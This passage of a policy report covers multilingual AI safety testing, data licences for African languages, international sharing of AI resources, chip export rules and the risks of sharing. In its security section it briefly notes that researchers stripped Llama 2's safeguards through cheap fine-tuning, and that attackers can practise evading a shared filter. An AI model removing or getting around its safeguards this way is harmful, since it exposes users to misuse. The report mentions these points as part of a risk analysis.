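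Large models tend to do well on every test, which makes scores on any two tests look related. Thellmann and colleagues therefore checked whether scores on translated tests predicted scores on local ones after accounting for a model's size and its skill in the language. The translated scores clearly did in four of seven comparisons, and two were borderline. For the test of facts about Sweden, they added nothing significant. That test was the only one without multiple-choice answers, which may explain part of the result. Machine translation is good in these languages, so translated tests are probably a worse guide to local performance in Ewe or Wolof.

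*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of tests translated into African languages. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic, warns that translated tests can make models look more capable than they are, and that developers who don't speak the language may not notice the errors.

*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) recommends translated tests for comparing languages and locally written tests where the answer depends on local knowledge. For safety research, this suggests translating requests for bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous everywhere, and paying local people to write the questions about fraud, medicine and elections.

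### Publishing a test or keeping it secret

Once a test is on the web, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. A high score may then show only that the model has seen the answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Ojo and colleagues say they can't rule it out for AfroBench because developers don't disclose their training data.

Translating a test offers little protection against contamination. IrokoBench's maths problems come from GSM8K, an English test that has been public since 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems in the same style, and some models scored up to 8 points lower on them, although the leading models showed little difference. Yao and colleagues found the same year that training a model on translated copies of a test raised its score on the English original, and that the usual checks for contamination did not detect this.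 If a model has memorised the English questions but can't fully use that memory in Hausa, contamination will also exaggerate the gap between its English and Hausa scores.

Publishing a test creates an extra problem for small languages. If a language has only a few megabytes of text online, the test can make up a noticeable share of a model's training data in that language.

But outsiders can find mistakes only in a test they can see. IrokoBench probably contains one. On the task about whether one sentence follows from another, every model in the detailed results scored between 31% and 34% in Lingala, about the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. This was true even when a program first translated the questions into English. Yet GPT-4o got 61% of the Lingala knowledge questions right, so it has some ability in the language. A mix-up in the Lingala file, perhaps sentences paired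 with the wrong answers, would explain the low scores better than weak models would. Anyone can check, because the researchers committed to releasing the data. If the test had been secret, readers might have concluded that AI is very poor at Lingala.

A compromise is to publish some prompts and hide the rest, as the industry group MLCommons does with its safety test, AILuminate. The Network took 400 of its prompts from AILuminate and put its test sets online, so developers can now train on them in several languages. A model trained to refuse those requests should be somewhat safer, but the institutes will need new prompts to measure progress.

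Hidden test questions also have to be held by an organisation that others can trust. Epoch AI drew criticism in 2025 when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's private maths test, and had access to most of the problems. Even a fully independent organisation has to send the questions to a closed model through the developer's interface and rely on the developer's promise not to train on them. Replacing questions regularly may be more practical. It is also affordable, at a few hundred dollars per language for translation, though writing new questions would cost more.

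### Licences that ask more of rich users

Most African datasets carry standard open licences, which set the same terms for everyone. Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that this produces unequal results, because a company with thousands of chips can turn a free Setswana dataset into a product long before a start-up in Gaborone can. Open-weight models have the same limitation. Stinckwich and colleagues report that no AI system has yet been formally recognised as a digital public good.

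Okorie and Omino launched the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License with other African researchers in September 2024. Users in developing countries, meaning any country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, can use and adapt the data for free. They must credit its creators, share adapted versions on the same terms and keep the data within developing countries unless they check where a recipient is. Users in high-income countries must first give the creators a benefit, such as money, computing time or training.

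A group at Maseno University in Kenya was the first to use the licence, according to *NOODL*, a page by CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre that helped write the licence. The group applied it to recordings of Dholuo, a language with about five million speakers. In *noodl*, an analysis for the Mozilla Foundation, Tarkowski (2026) found no other dataset that used the licence.

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) describes a licence from the South African company Lelapa AI. Under the Esethu licence, data is free for research anywhere and for African companies. Other companies pay a fee, which goes towards recording more of the dataset's language.

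| Licence | African start-up | American company | Chinese company | American university |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Commons Attribution | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Creative Commons Non-Commercial (Uhura) | No commercial use | No commercial use | No commercial use | Free for research |
| Nwulite Obodo | Free | Benefit first | Free | Benefit first |
| Esethu | Free | Fee | Fee | Free for research |

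The non-commercial licence is an awkward choice for a safety test. It places the same restrictions on a start-up in Lagos as on Google. Lawyers also disagree about what "non-commercial" means, so a developer that runs Uhura before releasing a product might reasonably wonder whether it is breaking the terms.

The Nwulite Obodo licence has odd results too. Alibaba can use the Dholuo recordings on the same terms as a Kenyan start-up, while a university in Portugal has to negotiate. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, Chinese users would have five years to comply. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* defines a developing-country user as both a citizen and a resident, so an Ethiopian researcher in Dublin would apparently owe a benefit for using Ethiopian data. CIPIT also mentions limits on commercial use, but Tarkowski found no general limit in the legal text.

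Enforcement is the bigger weakness. A community can't easily prove that a company trained on its recordings when the company keeps its training data secret. A licence also works only where users need permission. In June 2025 two American judges ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. If courts treat speech data the same way, a licence based on copyright will have little force in the United States, which has the most AI companies.

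Fees may also raise little money. Rajab and colleagues project that fees could expand their isiXhosa dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 in a year. But they assume monthly income of 1% of the dataset's original cost, growing by 20% a quarter, which adds up to about 16% of that cost over the year. At the same price per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech.

### Using data without handing it over

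In a data trust, trustees hold the rights to data for the people who supplied it, decide who may use it and have a legal duty to act in the suppliers' interest. They can bargain for thousands of speakers at once. But trustees need salaries and legal advice, and speakers may disagree about who should represent them. Tarkowski thinks the Nwulite Obodo licence needs such an institution to manage access and enforce its terms.

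Secure analysis lets researchers study records they can't take away. Researchers using OpenSAFELY, a British system for health records, write their code on dummy data. The system runs the code where the real records are held, and staff check the results before releasing them. AI companies could offer the same for incident and usage data. A Kenyan institute could then count, without reading anyone's conversations, how often a model gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili. The company would still decide which records to include.

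Federated learning applies the idea to training. For example, a coordinator sends a model to several hospitals, and each hospital trains it on its own patients' data and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The coordinator averages the changes, sends out the new version, and repeats the process. In 2022 researchers used this method to train a model on brain scans from 71 sites on six continents. The model, which finds the edges of tumours, did considerably better than one trained only on public scans. However, every site needs suitable chips and staff, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct private data from the parameter changes. The participants also have to agree on who owns the finished model.

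### Who benefits, and who gets left out

Critics argue that rich countries take data and labour from poor ones while keeping control and profit for themselves. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found a version of this in African evaluation projects and called it "extractive collaboration".

The best-documented labour case concerns safety work. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to have Kenyan workers label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, which helped to train a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2, which on these figures is at most 16%. Sama said the rate also had to cover its other costs. Low pay isn't inevitable, since Bayes and colleagues say they paid all their translators more than the local living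 wage.

In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media collected about 300 hours of Māori speech in 2018 and built its own speech recognition system. It refused to release the recordings openly because it feared a new form of colonisation. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model, and listed 1,381 hours of Māori audio in its training data. Te Hiku's control over its own recordings did not prevent a foreign company from training a model on the language.

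Defenders of open data reply that restrictions can harm small languages. For years, African researchers trained translation systems on JW300, a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses' publications in more than 300 languages. Then they learned that the publisher's terms didn't allow this, and the publisher refused their request for permission. For some languages, no comparable data was available. A developer with hundreds of languages to choose from may also skip Dholuo if using it means negotiating with a committee in Maseno. Dholuo speakers would then get worse and probably less safe models.

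Restrictive licences can also allow the release of data that would otherwise be withheld. Rajab and colleagues mention a collection of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a Namibian dialect, which its creators never released because they could find no licence that would benefit the contributors. Communities often can't choose a restrictive licence, because many funders require that the data they pay for carry no restrictions.

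Only one dataset uses the Nwulite Obodo licence, so nobody can yet tell whether such terms deter developers. Training data and tests may need different terms anyway. A company can build a product from 1,000 hours of speech, but 500 test questions are worth much less to it, and speakers benefit when developers use those questions. The licence already lets a community choose what benefit it receives, so Dholuo speakers could ask a developer to test its models in Dholuo and publish the results instead of paying a royalty.

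## Why would richer states share, and what holds them back?

A community that holds rare data can sometimes ask a developer for computing time or testing in exchange for it. Most countries have little else that a frontier developer needs, so they depend on richer states, companies and foundations being willing to share. These donors usually want something in return, which affects what they offer.

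### Three motives and three things to share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts to bring AI's economic and social benefits to more countries. Their report, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, describes three things that states and companies could share:

- development resources, which include compute, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods
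- access to finished AI systems, for example at lower prices in poorer countries
- financial proceeds, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from AI-driven growth

The report also describes three motives for sharing. Some donors want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want them to have technological self-determination, meaning the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit their own needs. Donors with geopolitical motives want allies, customers, or support for their preferred rules on AI.

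| Motive | What suits it | What suits it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Cheap access, money, internet connections, tools for health and farming | Training clusters that few people can use yet |
| Self-determination | Chips, skills and data | Access that a foreign supplier can switch off |
| Geopolitics | Chips or access with conditions | Cash or open-weight models with no conditions |

Dennis and colleagues discuss most of the pairings in the middle column, and the last column follows from the same reasoning. A cheap foreign chatbot may satisfy a finance ministry that wants growth, but it will not satisfy a science ministry that wants self-determination. Safety researchers mostly need development resources, which security officials worry most about sharing, although researchers need only small amounts.

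The report lists five obstacles. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, and companies and states may have too little reason to share. Sharing could also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. Rivalry between leading states limits what they will share and with whom, and a donor can use its help to pressure the recipient. In a summary with the same title, Clare, Manning and Dennis point out that a donor with geopolitical aims may see the recipient's dependence as an advantage.

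### The offers so far

The UN's proposal fits the growth motive best. In February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) reports that he described this as less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue. The article mentions no pledges. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to raise most of the money.

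Three billion dollars is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, and would pay for the research compute behind only a few frontier models. But it would be a huge sum for safety research, because one per cent of it, $30 million, would cover about four years of the 2.5 million GPU-hours a year that Shikoh Gitau estimates Africa needs.

China is offering other countries a new organisation and training. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. The founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) also lists Brazil,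 Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, and reports that 10 signatories are African and 12 are Asian.

Governments usually have to ratify such an agreement before it takes effect. Xinhua, China's state news agency, describes very general aims: AI should be beneficial, safe and fair. Its report mentions no budget or chips. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report. That is half the number of training places India offers foreign officials each year, though only some of India's are in AI.

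China would struggle to offer many chips, since Huawei makes a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does and Chinese developers want everything Huawei makes. China can easily offer open-weight models, which its companies already give away.

The American offer is mainly a sales programme. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Approved groups can get faster export licence reviews, better access to federal credit, and help from American diplomats. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, at least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and the department prefers proposals for countries where American companies compete with Chinese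 ones.

The department received 78 applications and in November chose 33 groups, led by 19companies including Microsoft and IBM. The chosen groups get government support but no contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. The programme may help a ministry that has money and wants a working system, but it offers no obvious help to a laboratory in Accra that can't pay. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. An earlier American scheme from 2024, the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, was closer to aid, with $100 million for training and access in developing countries.

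The largest recent transfer of chips is also a sale. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the United States will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the U.S. government's new official term for AI.) American companies will run up to 200,000 of them in their own data centres in Qatar, and Qatar's national AI company will get up to 100,000. Qatar, with about three million people, could have more than six times as many chips as India's subsidised pool.

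Gulf states are donors as well as customers. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion AI for Development initiative for Africa in November 2025. It also works with the Gates Foundation on AI for farmers. Dennis and colleagues mention another $1 billion project, in which Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 plan to build digital infrastructure for Kenya and a laboratory in Nairobi to support local developers.

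Charitable money is scarcer than these announcements suggest. Less than 1% of AI investment goes towards social impact, according to a paper by the Emirates Foundation and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, cited in Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026). If that is a share of the $258.7 billion of venture capital that AI attracted in 2025, the amount is less than $2.6 billion. Martin Tisné's organisation, Current AI, started in 2025 with about $400 million from governments, foundations and companies.

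The Emirates Foundation paper is unusual in naming independent evaluation as something philanthropists should fund. Most other offers concern hardware, products or general skills, and would benefit safety researchers only if someone reserved a share for them.

### Who can get American chips?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese companies began renting the chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips while data centres in the region sold computing time to Chinese customers.

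An American rule to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set out the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) because it fears that America's rivals could use rented chips to develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a lot of computing to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

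"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the limit works out as

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750. That many H100s running day and night would provide about 6.6 million GPU-hours a year, more than two and a half times Gitau's estimate for Africa.

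The limit should therefore not stop a researcher in Kinshasa from renting four GPUs, even though the Democratic Republic of the Congo is under an arms embargo. The paperwork might still stop her, because a cloud company may find it easier to turn away such a small customer than to document who owns her institution. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre won't supply information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use.

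Donated hardware is harder to send. Exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to organisations based in embargoed countries, which Katten lists as including Afghanistan, the Central African Republic, Eritrea and Haiti. All four are very poor and far from having a frontier developer. Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana are not among the countries for which exporters need a licence, so the price of an H100 is a bigger obstacle for a laboratory in Nairobi than American export law.

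The bureau also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the roughly 40 countries that already needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The bureau says they have a higher than normal risk of diversion, where someone might send the chips on to a forbidden buyer. American companies are exempt if they report their shipments. Microsoft can therefore bring chips to its own data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but a Brazilian university that wants to own the same chips will generally need one. The exemption makes sense for preventing diversion, but it encourages Brazil to keep renting from foreign companies.

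A licence requirement still allows exports, and officials will review applications case by case. They could make access much easier for researchers by quickly approving small shipments to universities. But the terms have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide system of licences. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but formally withdrew it only in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A government planning a computing centre that will need new chips every few years cannot safely assume that today's terms will last.

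### Access in return for safety rules

Dennis and colleagues suggest that rich states could offer AI's benefits to countries that accept common safety rules. Countries may otherwise stay out of a safety agreement because they fear it would hold back their own AI companies. Access to good models or chips would compensate them.

The precedent is the sharing of nuclear technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, under which the United States helped other countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and research if they promised not to build weapons with it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, sends inspectors to check such promises. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons agree not to get them and to accept inspections, and they have a right to peaceful nuclear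 technology. The states with nuclear weapons also agreed to work towards disarmament.

Most countries have kept their side of the treaty, which supports Dennis and colleagues' view that such bargains can succeed. But civilian nuclear help sometimes spread dangerous skills and materials. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although other scholars dispute how much of this the help caused.

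Competition between suppliers also weakened the conditions. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium, which the United States was unwilling to supply. India's test had by then led the main exporters to start talks on common rules, but they took until 1992 to agree that buyers without nuclear weapons should open all their nuclear sites to inspection.

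AI suppliers face the same problem. Suppose that the United States asks for strict safety rules and China asks for none. If a country can accept only one offer, it will accept the American one only if

value of the American offer − value of the Chinese offer > cost of following the American rules.

Countries may gain little by accepting American conditions in exchange for access to models. Chinese open-weight models trail the American frontier by about seven months, and anyone can download them without accepting any conditions. A country that mainly wants a decent health chatbot would lose little by using one of these instead. Refusing a deal on chips would leave a country much worse off, because Huawei can't come close to matching Nvidia's output. A bargain over large numbers of chips therefore has a better chance than one over access to models, at least until Chinese chip production catches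 up.

Many countries will accept both offers. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Shanghai agreement in July and still rely heavily on American cloud companies. In November the United States put both on its new licence list. The official reason was diversion, but the listing gives both governments another reason to want a second supplier.

Some countries would also give up more than others by following the rules. Kenya would give up almost nothing by promising not to train a dangerous frontier model, because no Kenyan company could train one. The Emirates and South Korea would give up more, and their promises would matter more. So the bargain is easiest to reach with the countries whose AI development poses the least risk. Their agreement could still be useful if it covered foreign data centres in their territory or the reporting of AI incidents.

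The Qatar deal shows that a powerful supplier can attach conditions. Qatar has to control physical and remote access to the chips and check who the customers are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. These conditions protect the chips from theft and unauthorized users. The announcement lists no requirement to test the models that Qatar trains on the chips. Adding one would be a modest change to an existing contract and would show whether buyers object to testing.

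Checking how a buyer uses AI chips would be harder than checking a nuclear promise. Inspectors can measure uranium, and they could count chips, but a count wouldn't show whether the chips were running a weather forecast or training a model to write computer viruses. The buyer would have to share logs or accept monitoring equipment, which it may see as spying.

A common minimum standard among suppliers would remove much of the temptation to shop around, but the United States and China would both have to join. Xi called in July for more awareness of AI's risks and for people to keep control of it, according to InfoCom. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI, probably a criticism of American export controls. An agreement limited to secure data centres and incident reports seems easier to reach than one on what models may do.

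### What is dangerous to share?

The security risk of a transfer depends on how much it adds to what a malicious user could already do and on whether the supplier can take it back.

| Transfer | Main danger | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Course on how to evaluate models | Very little | No |
| Ordinary safety test | Developers may train on the answers | No, once public |
| Test on weapons or hacking | Questions and answers may help an attacker | No, once public |
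| Filter that detects harmful requests | An attacker can practise getting past it | Only if the supplier runs it |
| A few rented GPUs | Little that money can't already buy | Yes |
| Tens of thousands of chips | Training a powerful model, or diversion | Hardly |
| Ordinary access to a closed model | Misuse and distillation | Yes |
| Closed model without its safeguards | Serious misuse | Yes, but not what users have learned |
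| Weights of a new frontier model | Anyone can remove its safeguards | No |

Training in evaluation is among the safest things to share. Learning to brief annotators or check an automated judge gives someone almost nothing that would help with an attack. A course on breaking into computer networks could help with one, though universities in many countries already teach this to security students.

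Most test methods are also safe to share, and the Network shared those from its multilingual exercise. But a biology test that contains correct answers about making a pathogen more infectious should stay private. An institute can still teach its partners how it built and scored such a test, or run the test for them and share only the result.

Dennis and colleagues recommend sharing defensive tools because these also protect the donor. A computer virus or a pandemic can spread from one country to another, so a rich state gains when its neighbours can detect them early. Their example is the United States sharing satellite tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space. However, some defensive tools work equally well for attack. Software that finds a weakness in a hospital's network helps only if the hospital fixes the weakness before a criminal uses the same software to find it, and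 poorer hospitals are often slow to repair their systems. The supplier could keep such a tool on its own machines and report weaknesses only to the owner of each network.

The danger from sharing compute depends on how much is shared. Anyone with the money can already rent the 16 H100s needed to study DeepSeek's R1, so giving that many to a Ghanaian university adds very little risk. But 100,000 chips as fast as an H100, the number reserved for Qatar's national company, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The company would then have enough hardware, though it would still need people who know how to carry out the run.

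Access to a closed model can also help someone copy it by distillation. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 billion tokens. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, a typical research grant of $1,000 in credits buys 100 million tokens, a fortieth of the amount used for R1, so developers can safely be generous with grants of this size. Access to a version without safeguards is riskier and should be limited to supervised evaluators.

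Releasing a model's weights is the hardest transfer to reverse. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix faults or withdraw the model. It loses these powers once people have downloaded the weights. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but criminals will ignore it. Users can also remove the model's safeguards with further training, as researchers at Palisade Research did in 2023 with a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

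The US AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the November rule removed that control, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The control had never covered open-weight models, so it would not have prevented a developer from publishing its weights.

Outside researchers depend on open weights, but donors can avoid much of this conflict by helping them run models that are already public. Hosting GLM-5.3 for a university in Dhaka doesn't give its weights to anyone who couldn't already download them. The difficult cases are new models well ahead of any open one. A developer could delay their release or run outsiders' experiments on its own machines.

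Dennis and colleagues raise another security worry, about races between developers. They cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology can make a race worse. If a leader's help brings a laggard close enough to have a chance of winning, the laggard may take risks it would otherwise have avoided. This is a good reason to be careful about sharing training methods with a serious competitor, but it hardly applies to Senegal, which would not become a contender even with a hundred times the GPU-hours its safety researchers might use.

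The security case against sharing is strong for new frontier weights, models without safeguards and very large clusters, but weak for nearly everything a new safety research group needs. If officials apply one policy to all of these as "AI technology", they will share either too much with Qatar or too little with Senegal.

### Will markets spread AI anyway?

Donors may be wasting their money if companies will soon sell or give AI to everyone, and there is good evidence that they will. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the prices of advanced models are falling quickly. Conversational AI spread around the world without an aid programme. Developers also removed most of the differences between languages in how their best models respond to simple harmful requests.

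Markets do less for people who can't pay or can't get online. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37% of people were online in 2023, according to Dennis and colleagues. Low-income countries also buy almost no American cloud computing. Even where companies sell AI, they have little reason to sell the ability to test it. Everyone who uses a model in Hausa benefits if someone finds its failures, whether or not they paid for the search, so few people will pay.

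The objection therefore holds for chatbots but mostly not for safety research. It is also a good argument against government help for profitable exports, which is roughly what Winter-Levy and Tawil fear about the American programme. Any donor can ask whether a company would have supplied the same thing within a year or two. A company probably would have supplied an English-speaking office assistant in Lagos, but probably not a three-year study of medical advice in Hausa.

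### GPUs or malaria nets?

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and only 17% of the targets for the UN's development goals are on track for 2030. GiveWell, which compares charities, estimates that its top-rated malaria charities can save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, the $20,500 spent training one fellow in Cape Town could have saved about four lives. Guterres's $3 billion could in theory save 600,000 lives, though charities would find it hard to spend that much equally well.

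This is a serious objection, and showing that AI may also help the poor one day does not answer it. A donor would need a reason to think the fellow will do as much good as the malaria nets. The fellow might do that much good if, for example, she found that a chatbot used by millions of people gives wrong doses of a common medicine. Nobody has measured how often fellows achieve anything like this.

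Money for sharing AI resources often comes from different budgets than money for global health. UK AISI would not have spent its Alignment Project money on malaria nets, and Nvidia would not fund nets if it stopped donating GPUs. Much of the help that safety researchers need would also cost the donor little. India has idle chips to lend, and a frontier developer could give credits to a hundred research groups for $100,000.

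The reply fails when a government takes the money from its aid budget. In a low-income country with frequent power cuts, a GPU cluster looks like a poor use of aid compared with vaccines, schools or the power supply. Dennis and colleagues also suggest starting with basic digital infrastructure and with AI applications that serve development goals, because these are promising and carry little risk. Clinics and schools need electricity and internet connections as much as AI researchers do, so money spent on this infrastructure would be useful even if the AI projects failed. Safety research should compete for money from science, security and technology budgets, where the alternatives are less urgent.

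### Gifts that create dependence

A country that builds its research around foreign help can lose that help suddenly. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could break its promises and leave a recipient worse off than if it had never counted on the help. A donor can also demand that researchers use only its cloud or avoid building a competing model. Dennis and colleagues cite a precedent in climate policy, where restrictive patent and licensing terms made it hard for countries to adapt green technology they received under the Kyoto Protocol.

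Countries that receive no help also depend on foreign suppliers. A Kenyan university that pays for foreign models and rents foreign chips can lose its access too, and it has less money left to prepare for that. Refusing a gift would leave it with the same suppliers and higher bills. A gift can still deepen the dependence, though, if it leads the university to give up a local server or let its engineers go.

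Security concerns make donors' help less reliable. Donors like cloud access partly because they can change or withdraw it at any time, so a recipient can't safely build a ten-year research programme on it. A donor that gives up this control makes its help more reliable but can no longer stop misuse by withdrawing access. Donors will probably insist on keeping control of powerful models and large clusters, but they could give it up for a few GPUs at almost no risk.

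Recipients can ask for terms that limit the damage from losing access. A contract could guarantee a year's notice before access ends, list the only reasons for ending it sooner, and leave researchers free to use other suppliers. Dennis and colleagues think donors will probably need to accept some way of being held to their commitments. On their own, small countries have little power to insist on such terms, but a group such as the African Union could negotiate one set for its members.

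Researchers can also protect themselves against losing access by writing tests that run on several models and keeping their data at home. They can then change suppliers within weeks, and their results will be easier to compare when the original model is no longer available. Skills, published methods and downloaded open-weight models are the safest gifts because no donor can take them back. A laboratory with one modest server of its own could keep using them after a donor closed its account.

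## Where are AI safety norms set, and who takes part?

A laboratory can own its server, data and tests and still have no say in which dangers developers must look for. That depends on safety norms, the shared expectations, binding or not, about which AI risks matter, how to test for them and what is acceptable. Some are laws, and others are part of a company's policy. People set them in at least six kinds of places, and most countries can take part in only some of these.

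| Where | Who decides | How it reaches a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own risk thresholds | The company's leaders | The company applies them before it releases a model |
| Laws in large markets | Legislators in that market | Fines, or loss of the market |
| Evaluation methods | Mainly the Network's ten members | Testers adopt them, and regulators may refer to them |
| Technical standards | National standards bodies, by vote | Laws and contracts refer to them |
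| Summits | Each government or company chooses whether to sign | Public promises |
| UN bodies | All 193 member states | Reports and debate |

### Thresholds inside companies

Since 2023 leading developers have written policies that name a few dangerous abilities, such as being able to give real help to someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon. Staff test new models for these abilities, and if a model crosses a threshold, the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists policies of this kind from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

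Nobody outside an AI company votes on its safety policy, and the company can rewrite it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A Brazilian scientist who thinks a threshold in such a policy is too high can publish her objections, but she has no formal way to change it.

The American government has a closer relationship with the companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers can voluntarily give federal agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google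 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### Laws with a market behind them

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Parliament and the governments of the 27 member states passed it. A law like this needs the support of at least 15 of those governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and countries outside the EU have no vote. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

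Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 with comments from about a thousand participants. For the most advanced models, the Code covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it set their own risk thresholds but have to justify them to a regulator. California's SB 53 similarly requires large frontier developers to publish their safety policies and follow them. Both laws have given company policies some legal force.

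Legislators outside the EU often borrow from EU law, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. According to Okolo and Raji, AI bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort AI systems by risk, as the EU does. They cite critics who doubt that the European approach suits countries with different economies and weaker enforcement. *The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University report (Cai and Guan, 2026), adds that a country may have to pay for compliance before it has an AI industry of its own.

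The Act protects people in Lagos only if a developer makes the same changes to its model everywhere. The EU has also delayed the obligations for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by 16 months. It did not delay the rules for the most capable models, so for now the law does more about catastrophic risks than about many everyday harms.

### The Network's new name

The Network dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and the Network does not include India, China or any Latin American country.

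When members met in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "safety" from the Network's name to reflect a new focus on measuring AI, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains the new focus mainly in terms of public trust, which the government considers vital to AI adoption. The American aims are more political. CAISI, which is part of the American standards agency NIST, takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names, so the change may have been partly a way to keep the United States involved.

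The Network publishes what its members agree on and lists the rest as open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points agreed in San Diego. For example, evaluators should state what a test is for, report their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. Members and companies left open whether evaluators should always have a theory of how the ability they measure could cause harm.

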